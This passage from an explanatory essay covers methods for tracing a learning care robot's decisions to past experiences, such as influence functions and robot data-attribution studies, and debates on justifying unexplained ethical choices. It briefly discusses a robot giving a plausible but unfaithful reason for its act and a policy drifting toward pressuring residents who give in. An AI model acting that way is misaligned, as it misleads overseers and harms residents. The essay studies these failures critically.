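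However, removing one experience at a time can miss a cause. If the outcomes had been +1, −1 and −1, the value would be −0.625 and the robot would leave. Removing just one of the bad evenings would raise the value to −0.25, and the robot would still leave. Removing both would raise it to 0.5, and the robot would press. The two evenings together caused the decision, but a technician who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

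Retraining a neural network can change its decisions even when the data stay the same. Cowling's copies of one policy, trained on identical demonstrations, differed widely in how often the arm moved at all. If a technician deletes one evening's data, retrains the network and gets a different decision, the difference may come from the random numbers used in training. To learn how the evening affects such robots on average, she can retrain many times with and without it and compare the averages. To learn how it affected her particular robot, she can fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the deletion differs.

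Either way, the test takes a lot of computing time. A round of training in RECAP averages about 200 chip-hours, so testing 300 evenings one by one would take about 60,000 chip-hours, or nearly seven years on a single chip.

### What the robot would have done next

A robot that had learned something different would have behaved differently, and so had different experiences afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) therefore separates two versions of the removal test. In the first, which Rege calls replay, the technician keeps all the later events as they were and asks what the altered robot would have learned from them. In the second, she lets the altered robot act again and gather its own later experience.

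The two versions can disagree even for the one-number robot. After the outcomes +1, +1 and −1, it left the resident alone at every refusal, so it recorded no more outcomes of pressing. Under replay, removing the bad evening leaves the value at 0.75, and the robot would press tonight. But a robot with a value of 0.75 would already have pressed at the next refusal. If that had upset the resident, its value would have dropped to −0.125, the same as the real robot's, and it would also leave her alone tonight. On this version, the bad evening made no difference to tonight's decision, because the robot would have learned to leave her alone a day later. Rege also constructs a case in which the two versions give opposite signs, so the same event counts as helpful in one and harmful in the other.

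Replay can show a nurse what the robot learned from that evening. If she wants to know whether the robot would treat the resident differently today had the evening gone better, she needs the second version. Rege proves that replaying records cannot in general supply it, because the answer depends on how the resident would have reacted to a request the robot never made. Rege also shows that the logs can be enough if the robot influences later events only through its choice of action, its probability of each choice was recorded, and it sometimes took the other action. If the robot always leaves, its logs contain no such evidence about how the resident reacts to being pressed.

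### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions are the usual shortcut. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Instead of deleting an experience, the program calculates what would happen if training gave it very slightly more or less weight, and extrapolates from there to deleting it:

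change in f if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The symbols mean:

- **z** is the past experience under test, and **n** is the number of experiences in the training data.
- **θ** is the full list of the network's weights after training.
- **f** is the number to be explained, such as the probability of a second request in room 12.
- **ℓ(z, θ)** is the loss, a measure of how badly the network with those weights fits z.
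- **∇** marks a gradient, a list showing how much a quantity would change if each weight increased slightly. The raised **ᵀ** means that the program multiplies the lists together entry by entry and adds up the results.
- **H**, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, **H⁻¹**, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move, which is far where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it is steep.

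From right to left, the formula starts with the push that z gave to the weights, then calculates how far the weights would move without that push and how much that movement would change the decision.

A robot that takes a plain average of its outcomes has only one weight, the average itself, so the formula is easy to check. If the loss for each outcome is half its squared distance from the average, H equals 1. Two good evenings, scored +1 each, and one bad evening, scored −1, average one third. The gradient of the loss for the bad evening is the average minus the outcome, or 4/3. Dividing that by the number of evenings, three, gives a predicted rise of 0.44 if the bad evening is removed. The true rise is 0.67, from one third to 1. The estimate is poor because one evening in three is a large part of the data. With 200 good evenings and 100 bad ones, the estimate is much more accurate, but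 removing one bad evening barely changes the average. The predicted rise is 0.00444 and the true rise is 0.00446.

Koh and Liang tested their estimates by deleting images of handwritten digits from the training data and retraining the model. The estimates matched the results well, including for a small neural network.

### Why large networks are harder

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards from there in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because engineers often stop training early and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that the estimates were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones.

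Some researchers think this verdict is too harsh. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the estimates accurately predict something else, roughly how the finished network would shift if someone nudged it away from an example while keeping it close to its present state. That could still help a manufacturer repair a robot. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues corrected wrong predictions in language and image models with a few further training steps on the influential examples. But examples that help correct an error didn't necessarily cause it.

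*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that influence functions also assume the order of the data has no effect, which is false for deep networks. An example that helps a network learn "dog" early on may later make it harder for the network to tell a poodle from a terrier. The assumption holds for the robot that averages its outcomes, but it does not hold for the robot that moves its estimate halfway towards each outcome, and it would not hold for any robot that trains on one week's evenings after another.

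Tracing a decision also gets harder as the robot accumulates experiences. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) observes that the influence of a single example approaches zero as the dataset grows, and may become too small for the approximation to detect. Suppose ten thousand evenings each made the robot slightly more inclined to press lonely residents. Deleting the five most influential evenings would change nothing, so listing them would not explain the robot's behavior. The nurse would learn more from the combined influence of a group, such as every evening on which a family complained.

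Adding up the individual scores doesn't always give the influence of a group, though. For the robot with outcomes +1, −1 and −1, removing either bad evening raises the value by 0.375. Adding the two effects predicts that removing both evenings would give a value of 0.125, so the robot would still leave. The actual value without them is 0.5, so the robot presses.

Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the methods find the right kind of example. They trained pairs of language models, one on a full body of text and one on the same text with certain sentences removed, such as those showing a particular point of grammar. By comparing the two models, they confirmed that the first had learned the grammar from those sentences. They then tested whether three versions of the influence function ranked the sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always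 contain the grammar in question, and the results varied with the phenomenon, the size of the model and the method. If the same is true of robots, a search for what taught the care robot to press might return evenings related to refusals but miss the evening of the complaint.

### Tracing failures in robot arms

Robot researchers mostly use attribution to choose training data, which also lets them test whether an attribution method works. If a robot performs better after they delete the demonstrations that the method flags as harmful, the method has identified data that really affected the robot's behavior.

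*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) ranks human demonstrations by their estimated effect on whether a robot succeeds. It lets a trained policy attempt its task, then estimates how each demonstration affected the probability of every action the robot took. These scores count in a demonstration's favour if the attempt succeeded and against it if the attempt failed, so a demonstration that made the actions in failed attempts more likely ranks near the bottom.

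In one test of CUPID, a real robot arm was trained to pull a book from a shelf. People had demonstrated pulling the book out horizontally and, when another book lay on top, vertically. The two kinds of demonstration were equally common, but more of the horizontal pulls had a white background. When tested against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded in only 44 per cent of attempts. CUPID gave low scores to the horizontal pulls with a white background, and retraining on the data it selected raised success to 84 per cent. An earlier method, which compared the scenes in failed and successful attempts, seemed to attribute the failures to the book on top instead of the background.

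In another task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The bin was slid in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted in the rest. Agia and colleagues then made sliding unreliable by changing the bin's weight distribution, a change no camera could see. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, while policies trained on data selected by CUPID succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

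Each real-world figure comes from only 25 attempts, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. They show that groups of demonstrations caused the failures. They don't confirm the score of any single demonstration, which the nurse would want when she asks about one evening. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, which suggests the skill came from nearly all of them.

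In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ideal test. They trained many policies on random portions of the data, measured how well each one did, and fitted a score to every piece of data, so that the scores in a portion should add up to the performance of the policy trained on it. For larger networks, where training so many policies would take too much computing, they calculated the scores by tracing the effect of small changes in the data's weight through a whole training run. Across 50 simulated tasks, policies trained on the best-scoring tenth of the data did about 10 per cent better than those trained on data chosen by earlier methods.

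Dass and colleagues also found that scores for individual examples were noisy, so they grouped examples into stretches of movement or whole demonstrations. To avoid running every policy on a robot, they mostly measured how closely each policy matched a few held-out demonstrations. Cowling found that measure badly misleading for comparing policy designs. Dass and colleagues used it to compare data for a single design, and relying on it did little harm on the task where they checked it against real success rates.

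The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring data often looked alike, and sometimes came from the same robot. Similar scenes can go with very different actions, some helpful and some harmful. The nurse therefore can't find the evenings that led to the robot's decision just by looking for ones that resemble last night.

The main obstacle to doing this with the large networks that modern robots use has been the amount of computing required. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients and simplified the Hessian, which cut the calculation for a vision-language-action model with billions of weights from 8,055 hours on a graphics chip to 26. It then tested its rankings on a real two-armed robot, with 25 attempts at each of six tasks. A policy trained on the two thirds of the demonstrations that ATHENA ranked highest succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for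 all the data and 50 per cent for a random two thirds. The gain over using all the data could be chance, but the gain over the random selection is hard to explain that way, so the rankings do carry information about what the robot learned from. A day of computing is practical after an injury, but probably not after every refused tablet.

### Robots that gather their own experience

All these robots learned from a fixed set of recordings. Attribution is much weaker for reinforcement learning, where the robot's own actions produce its data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which introduced attribution for this kind of learning, looked only at an experience's effect within one round of training, and acknowledged that its scores don't clearly show what would have happened without that experience.

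In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the effect across rounds. In a simulated spacecraft-landing game, some experiences looked harmful in the short term but improved the final policy. A care robot's bad evening could help in the same way if it led the robot to try a gentler approach the next day.

Liu and colleagues then removed sets of experiences from the training of two simulated walking robots, retrained them, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the ranking and 0 is none, their method scored 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method. Taking account of how the altered robot would have gathered different data made almost no difference to the score. However, the comparison covered only two rounds of training, so Rege's distinction could still matter for the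 care robot, whose data could diverge over months.

A nurse could not use scores this low to tell which evening was responsible. Much better predictions are possible for a fixed dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) explains one specific trained network, with its random numbers held fixed, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's predictions about the effects of removing data as near-perfect. MAGIC needs a pass forwards and backwards through the entire training process for each decision it explains, and it works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training.

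### Answering "why" with a probability

A robot can also use its past to explain a choice without naming the events. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, wanted robots trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that ordinary people could follow. Such a robot might choose to go left because the value it has learned for going left is −0.181, which means nothing to most people. They proposed that it should answer that going left has a 73.6 per cent chance of reaching the goal. They worked out three ways to get this figure:

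- **From memory.** The robot records every action it takes in every situation. For each pair, it divides the number of times the action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times it took the action at all.
- **By learning.** The robot keeps a running estimate of the probability of success and updates it alongside the values it uses to choose.
- **By introspection.** The robot calculates the probability directly from those values with a logarithmic formula, and stores nothing extra.

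The memory version needs the most storage and gives the most direct figure, so Cruz and colleagues judged the other two against it. In simulated route-finding and object-sorting tasks, the learned and introspective versions gave figures close to those of the memory version.

If the care robot has asked again on 40 evenings like this one, and the resident took the tablet on 30 of them, the robot can estimate from memory that asking again has a 75 per cent chance of success. A nurse can understand that figure and could ask to see the 40 evenings. But the robot may not have acted on it. After the outcomes +1, +1 and −1, the success rate in memory is 67 per cent, yet the one-number robot leaves, because its rule gives the most weight to the latest evening. An estimate learned by the same halfway rule, starting from 0 and counting success as 1 and failure as 0, would be 37.5 per cent. This learned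 estimate is closer to the reason for the robot's choice, though the memory figure is a true summary of its past.

Both also depend on what the engineers counted as success, which may be a swallowed tablet whether or not the resident wanted it.

### Whether a remembered event drove the act

Robots that use language models can recount particular events. *IMPACT-VLA* mentions earlier work that used language models and records of a robot's attempts to diagnose failures. Marfil and colleagues list a robot that explains its behaviour from a collection of memories and models. A care robot might tell the nurse, "I asked again because on Tuesday she took it at the second request."

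This answer could be wrong about what happened on Tuesday, which the nurse can check in the log. It could also describe Tuesday correctly even though those events had no effect on last night's choice. A language model that has to give a reason can search hundreds of real events for one that sounds plausible, and the nurse can't detect this by checking whether the event happened.

If the robot keeps its lessons in writing, as LEXP does, a technician can test the claim without retraining anything:

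1. Load the policy and the written record as they stood last night, and replay the recording of the refusal 100 times.
2. Delete the lesson about Tuesday and do it again.
3. Put the lesson back, but change it to say that the resident refused the second request too, and do it once more.

If the robot asks again in 80 of 100 runs with the lesson, 79 without it and 81 with the altered one, the lesson was not the reason. If the count falls from 80 to 20 without the lesson and to 5 with the altered one, the robot's explanation was faithful. The explanation would be faithful even if the lesson were false, because a mistaken record can affect a decision just as an accurate one can.

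LEXP shows that changing a robot's written or pictured experience can change what it does, but not which piece of experience was responsible. Zeng and colleagues gave the same model two different demonstrations of towel folding. After one without mistakes, the robot grasped the near corners, tried the fold again and eventually gave up. After one that included a recovery from a mistake, it checked its grip on the edge and pulled the towel closer. When they tested the robot without its stored lessons, they removed all of them at once, and they acknowledge that they don't know which parts of its history produced its improvement.

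Deleting a lesson can also leave the decision unchanged even though the lesson mattered. The history of recent actions may include the same evening, or another lesson may cover the same point, as with the two bad evenings that had to be removed together. A technician who sees no change should look for such duplicates before telling the nurse that the robot's reason was made up.

### The records that tracing needs

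Nobody can run these tests without the right records. For a robot that learns in use, a technician needs at least the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Sensor log, chosen action and random numbers | Replaying the decision |
| Version of the policy, and the stored lessons at that moment | Replaying it on the robot that actually made it |
| Training data for every update, in order | Removing an experience |
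| Training settings, random seeds and saved stages of training | Retraining so that only the removal differs |

The manufacturer need not save every intermediate version of the network. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to robots that learn from demonstrations, rebuilds the missing versions by starting from the last saved one and repeating the updates. This works only if the manufacturer has kept the data and its order. When *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of language models, checks predictions by retraining, it also restarts from a saved stage of training and uses the same data order. It restores the state of the optimiser too, which consists of running totals that the training program keeps in addition to the weights. A manufacturer that archives only the weights of each release will not have these totals.

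In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused harm. Laws may also require some logging, which a later section covers.

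An ethical black box that works like a flight recorder would supply the first row of the table, and the second if it also recorded the policy version. That is usually enough for an aircraft, because an autopilot doesn't learn from earlier flights. The care robot does learn from experience, so investigators of a bad decision in April may need its recordings from February. They may also need recordings of evenings in other homes, if the manufacturer trained the robot on those.

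### Recorders in people's bedrooms

These recordings show residents in bed, confused, undressed or refusing their medicine, and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. In a private house, they would cover most of family life. Deleting the recordings after 30 days protects residents better, but then nobody can trace in April a habit that the robot picked up in February, even though it is still in the weights. The habit could be traced if the recordings were kept for years, but a curious employee or a thief could also watch them.

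Deleting a recording doesn't delete what the robot learned from it. If a family asks the manufacturer to remove every effect of the recordings of their mother's evenings, the manufacturer has to retrain the policy without them, as in the removal test. Comparing the old and new policies would show what those recordings had contributed. Once they are deleted, though, nobody can repeat the comparison for a later version.

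The manufacturer could delete each evening's video and keep only the compressed gradients that Xu and colleagues calculate, which are lists of numbers. It would first have to make sure that nobody could reconstruct a picture from them. The gradients would also become less useful with every update, because they depend on the weights the program had when it calculated them, and nobody could look at them to see what had happened that evening.

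How much a care home must record depends on how its robot learns. If the robot uses a network that learns from camera images, the home must keep the images, because the network can't be retrained without them. For the robot that keeps one number for each resident, the home must log each refusal with the date, what the robot did and the outcome. It could store ten years of these entries without a picture of anyone, but a list of refused tablets is still a medical record, and someone would have to decide who may read it.

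## Whether a decision can be justified when nobody can explain it

Suppose the home has deleted the February recordings and the technician's tests on the current policy are inconclusive, so nobody can tell the nurse why the robot asked the resident in room 12 again. The robot may still have done the right thing, but Alaieri and Vellino would deny that the nurse can know this. They hold that ethical decisions must be explainable with reasons and that nobody can assess a decision without an explanation.

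### Right acts, good reasons and grounds for belief

Someone who asks whether a robot's decision was justified may want to know whether the act was right, whether the robot acted on good reasons, or whether anyone is entitled to believe that the act was right. The answers are often the same, but they can differ.

Suppose a clear-headed resident refuses her tablet after thinking it over, and the robot leaves because its battery is low. Leaving was right, and the nurse is justified in believing so because she discussed the tablet with the resident that afternoon. But the robot did not act on a good reason. With the same battery level, it would also have left a resident who was too confused to understand what she was refusing.

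Now suppose the robot asks again because it has read in the resident's chart that she is often confused in the evening and must not miss the tablet. Her doctor stopped the tablet at noon but forgot to update the chart. Asking again was wrong, since the tablet could now harm her. Yet the robot acted on good reasons, and a nurse who had read the same chart would have been entitled to believe that the robot was right to ask.

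A robot can also do the right thing for good reasons without anyone being able to tell. It might detect slurring in a resident's speech that is too faint for people to hear, and fetch a nurse even though the resident has asked it to leave her alone. If the robot can't report the slurring, the staff will know only that it ignored her clear request.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from philosophy that covers part of this. An act is externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it on balance, and internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it. Leaving with a low battery was externally justified, and asking again because of the outdated chart was internally justified. But an agent can have a good reason and act on something else. If the robot with the low battery also had "she is clear-headed" in its memory,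 its act was internally justified even though it didn't leave for that reason. A technician still needs the tests for a faithful explanation to find out what the robot acted on.

Alaieri and Vellino also want the robot to act for the right reasons. They say an ethical robot must conform to ethical norms as the result of a process that morally obliges it to do so. A robot that left residents alone only when its battery ran down would not qualify, even if leaving them alone was often the right thing to do.

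### The right answer that nobody recognises

Alaieri and Vellino imagine a robot facing a complicated version of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. There are too many options and consequences for a person to work through, but the robot works perfectly and picks the morally correct action. A human with less computing power wrongly concludes that the action was unethical. Alaieri and Vellino conclude that this person has no grounds for trusting the robot.

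During a power cut in a nursing home, a robot might appall the staff by passing a resident who is calling for help and going to a man who seems to be asleep. It would do this because it had calculated from the sensors in forty rooms that this would save the most lives.

The story does show that an act can be right even when people have no grounds to believe it is. Readers know that the robot chose correctly, but only because Alaieri and Vellino stipulate it. The staff are not told this, so they cannot distinguish a brilliant decision from a malfunction caused by a broken sensor.

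But even without an explanation, it could help them to check afterwards what happened to both residents, have an independent program repeat the calculation, or look at how the robot did in a hundred earlier emergencies. People accept a calculator's answer to a long multiplication for similar reasons, without following the steps.

An explanation may not even be available. The problem was supposed to be too big for a human to work through, so a full account of the robot's calculation might be too long for the staff to follow, and a short one might leave out the readings that determined the decision. Alaieri and Vellino hope for an explanation that people can understand, but this becomes less likely as the dilemma gets harder.

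The staff may also have done the arithmetic correctly. Alaieri and Vellino describe the robot's choice as optimal "from the consequentialist point of view", but a nurse might think that nobody should walk past a person begging for help, whatever the expected number of deaths. Even a rough explanation would be useful. If the robot could report that it had compared only expected deaths, the nurse would know that she disagreed with its values and that more sensors would not settle the disagreement.

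### What the people affected are owed

The best argument for requiring explanations is based on the resident, whom the robot's decision was about, rather than on the nurse's need to know. If the resident's daughter asks why the robot pressed her mother, "it handles 99 per cent of refusals well" does not answer her question, even if that is true and the robot handled this refusal well.

The home could justify the act to the daughter by saying that her mother had missed two doses, that a third missed dose would have been dangerous, and that any good nurse would have asked again. This may be all the daughter wants, and nobody needs to understand the robot's policy to say it. But if the robot asked again because the chair beside the bed was empty, this justification, though true, leaves out something she had a right to hear, which is that her mother was treated differently from residents with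 visitors. The person affected therefore has a claim to some explanation as well as a justification, at least where the real cause might wrong her.

People can also contest a decision more easily when they know the reasons for it. If the robot pressed a resident because it had classified her as confused, her daughter can point out that she wasn't wearing her hearing aid. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that when a single network mixes moral limits with the pursuit of its task, people have no point at which to challenge or revise a decision. A success rate doesn't let people contest a decision in this way, because one resident can hardly dispute the rate, and it would barely change if her complaint were upheld.

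The remaining argument is that a robot's decisions can be right by luck. Suppose the robot leaves whenever its battery is low, and the battery is usually low by the end of the round, on a corridor where the residents happen to be clear-headed. Its record there will be excellent until someone moves the charging station. An act that was right by luck gives nobody a reason to rely on the next one, and a long run of such acts is not much better if they all depend on the same coincidence. A defender of track records can answer that careful testers would vary the battery level, but they would have to think of doing so first, and an explanation is one way to find out what to vary.

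### Relying on what works

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Durán and Formanek discuss computer simulations whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. They argue that a scientist can still be justified in believing a simulation's result if a reliable process produced it, and that people can establish that the process is reliable without following the calculations. People can check that the program correctly implements its model, compare its output with measurements, test whether the results hold up when the assumptions vary, look at the history of similar programs, and draw on experts' knowledge.

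The ethicist Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a treatment with good trials and no known mechanism deserves more confidence than one with a plausible mechanism and no trials. London therefore thinks regulators should ask for evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a specified task, and should not insist that it be interpretable.

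These arguments refute the general premise that people can never assess a decision without an explanation. If it were true, generations of doctors would have had no grounds for prescribing aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. The arguments also apply fairly well to the care robot on factual matters, such as whether it picks up the right tablet.

Trials fit the robot's ethical decisions less well. Everyone wants the outcome that a trial of aspirin measures, such as less pain, but before testing whether the robot should press residents to take a tablet, people would have to agree on which refusals it ought to accept. Patients can also usually decline a drug, whereas a resident who has just refused a tablet has not agreed to take part in a trial of persuasion. A robot that is still learning may also have a different policy from the one it had last year, while the ingredient in aspirin stays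 the same.

### Which decisions need explaining

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argued against a general demand for explainable AI. He held that a decision needs an explanation because it could harm someone, not because of the kind of machine that made it. Nobody needs to know why a robot took the left-hand corridor, even if a huge neural network chose it. This seems right, and it means that only a small share of a care robot's decisions need explaining.

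Robbins raises a more troublesome problem. People want an explanation so that they can check whether the machine relied on acceptable considerations. To check this, they must know which ones are acceptable. But if they know that, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need opaque machine learning for the decision.

A nurse can partly escape the catch, because people can often recognise a bad reason that they could not have listed in advance. She doesn't need a full list of acceptable considerations to see that "she has no visitors" is not one of them. The home may also need machine learning to apply a consideration that is easy to write down. "Call a nurse if she is confused" is a short rule, but nobody knows how to hand-code a program that recognises confusion. Still, Robbins's argument implies that if the manufacturer can state what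 ought to decide between pressing and leaving, it should explain why it left that choice to a network.

### The same standard for nurses

Nurses, too, learn from experience how to treat a refusal, and nobody asks them to identify the particular experiences that taught them. A nurse asked why she pressed a resident may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with her decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who demand a detailed account of an algorithm's workings apply a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque too and are unaware of much of their own thinking. They argued that people should expect from machines the kind of explanation they accept from each other, which gives reasons and goals rather than inner mechanisms.

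This is a good objection to anyone who wants the nurse to have a diagram of the network. It is weaker against the demand for reasons, which Zerilli and colleagues accept in a human form. It also doesn't remove some differences between nurses and robots. The staff know roughly what a tired or impatient colleague is like, so they can predict her mistakes, but they have no such familiarity with a network that responds to empty chairs. A manufacturer can also install a bad habit in a thousand homes overnight, far beyond the one ward that a nurse with the same habit would affect.

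A simpler reason why the standard might reasonably be higher for robots is that they can be tested in ways a nurse can't. If the home has kept the robot's policy and recordings, a technician can replay last night with a visitor edited into the room to see whether the robot acts differently. If the home could easily have found out that its robot pressures lonely residents but chose not to check, its inability to run the same test on a nurse would be a poor excuse.

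### A record of good ethical decisions

A track record can justify belief if someone can score it, but ethical decisions are hard to score. If the home counted swallowed tablets, a robot that pesters residents until they give in would score well. Counting complaints could miss the residents who have no visitors to complain for them.

The obvious alternative is to compare the robot's decisions with human judgement. Jahn and colleagues mention Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, which predicted such judgements very accurately but still had systematic biases. A system can therefore agree closely with crowdsourced judgements and still make errors that always affect the same people.

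Suppose three experienced nurses watch recordings of 300 refusals and judge what the robot should have done. They agree on 240, and the robot did what they wanted in every one. The 3/n rule from the earlier discussion of testing puts its error rate on such clear cases below about 1.25 per cent. On the other 60, the nurses split two to one. If the robot sided with the majority in all 60, that would show only that it agrees with most of the nurses. These disputed cases are also the ones where families are most likely to want a reason.

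One response is to keep robots out of disputed cases. In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect less disagreement about how robots should behave than about how people should, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. Under this approach, the care robot would call a nurse whenever the refusal is of a disputed kind. It would then need to recognise such refusals, and that ability would need a record of its own.

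After an update, the home needs new trials. For ethical decisions, these are slow and expensive because people have to judge them. At five minutes per recording, three nurses who each judged 300 refusals would spend 75 hours in total. But some of this work can be reused. The nurses' judgement that the robot should have left Mrs. A alone that evening still applies when the policy changes, so the manufacturer can run each new version on the same recordings and compare its choices with the old verdicts. This stops working if engineers train the robot on those recordings, since it could then do well on them and badly elsewhere, or if the nurses change their minds about how to treat a refusal.

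### Decision trees and changing norms

Whether a robot should be able to follow such a change is part of an older dispute about which kind of learning program to use. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a bank whose program rejects black mortgage applicants although nobody has told it their race. If the program is a neural network, or comes from a genetic algorithm, which develops programs through repeated variation and selection, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an inspector might discover that it uses past addresses, which correlate with race.

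Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wanted programs that take over social functions to be predictable. They compared this with the legal principle of *stare decisis*, under which judges follow earlier rulings. This matters because people can only sign contracts sensibly if they know how a court will treat them. Similarly, a resident who knows that the robot will accept her second "no" can refuse a tablet without dreading an argument.

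Chris Santos-Lang, who also writes on machine ethics, defends neural networks and genetic algorithms against this preference. He argues that transparency and predictability are norms of the present age, and that the norms of any age must be free to change. He adds that people are less vulnerable than machines to criminal hackers partly because they are not fully transparent or predictable. This point has some merit, since a dishonest visitor who learns that the robot never asks again when someone is in the chair can exploit this every evening, in every home with the same robot, while human nurses would each react a little differently.

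However, a system that learns from everyone it meets can be easier to attack than a fixed one. Users were able to corrupt the chatbot Tay, for example, because it adapted to them.

The argument from changing norms also conflates two kinds of change. Fifty years ago, many nurses would have pressed a resident much harder than they would now, so a robot built then on fixed rules would be objectionable today. But if a robot starts pressing harder because tired residents give in, its policy has drifted without the norm improving. People can tell reform from drift only if they can see what changed. A decision tree is better than a network for this because the home can compare last year's questions with this year's. A tree can also learn, since engineers can fit a new one whenever the nurses' verdicts change, whereas the network that folds towels is frozen and will never change.

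Santos-Lang's point is a stronger objection to fixed principles than to readable ones. A robot might avoid both problems if it could learn its principles from cases and put them in a form people can read.

### GenEth and the refused medicine

GenEth is a program of this kind. An ethicist gives it cases, each with two possible actions, and says which action is better. The program then looks for a principle that yields the ethicist's verdict in every case. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, a separate paper on the program, works through the case of a patient who has refused a medicine when reminded to take it. The choice is whether to notify an overseer, such as a doctor, not whether to press the patient.

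For each case, the ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. If notifying prevents harm (+1) and not notifying permits it (−1), the difference for that duty is +2 in favour of notifying.

| What the medicine does | Preventing harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
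| Prevents harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | notify |
| Gives a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | do not notify |
| Gives a considerable benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | notify |

The program started with no duties and acquired them from the ethicist as the cases required. At first, the ethicist scored the considerable benefit the same as the small one. The two cases then had the same scores but opposite verdicts, which the program reported as a contradiction. The ethicist had to change a verdict or find a difference between the cases, and chose to widen the scale for benefit.

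To learn the principle, GenEth begins with one so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle no longer approves any wrong action. If this also excludes a right one, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it. From the three cases, it learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

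- It scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm.
- It scores at least 3 higher on benefit.
- It scores no more than 1 lower on preventing harm, no more than 3 lower on benefit and no more than 1 lower on autonomy.

For the medicine with a small benefit, notifying the overseer fails all three conditions. It scores only 2 higher than not notifying on benefit, and 2 lower on autonomy. Not notifying meets the last condition, so the robot does not notify the overseer.

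In a new case, the medicine again had a small benefit, but the patient would not respond at all. The ethicist wanted the overseer notified, although the scores matched those of the patient who had refused. The program reported the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by adding a duty to maintain interaction with the patient.

A robot that chooses by such a principle can give the condition that decided its choice, and people can trace that condition to the cases behind it. This explanation is also the robot's proposed justification, so the nurse can dispute it directly. She will probably dispute the scoring. If she treats one missed blood-pressure tablet as a real harm, with a difference of +2, the three-case principle favours notifying; if she treats it as a small benefit forgone, the principle favours not notifying. If she scores the harm in between, at +1, notifying meets the first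 condition and not notifying meets the last, so each action counts as preferable to the other and the robot has a tie. Anderson and Anderson describe verdicts on untested cases as provisional, and this one would need another case from the ethicist.

### How GenEth did with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

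The result is weaker than it looks. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases that the program had learned from. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. The test also measures agreement with only a few ethicists, who could all make the same mistake.

The most disagreement was over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the decision as final, which was also the area closest to room 12. Anderson and Anderson comment that people are less likely to hand this sort of choice to a machine because it is so ethically sensitive. By their own rule about genuine disagreement, a care robot should perhaps leave the choice to the nurse.

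The Andersons' method needs very few examples. In MedEthEx, an earlier program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen built, three duties could combine in 18 ways, and four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered them all. A neural network would normally need far more. In Scientific American, the Andersons describe also putting an ethical principle into a robot, which used it to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine.

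When they fitted a decision tree to their six driving cases, it covered fewer new cases than GenEth's principle and was harder to read. A tree is therefore not always the most transparent choice, though six cases from one area are little evidence for a general conclusion.

### Agents that learn reasons from corrections

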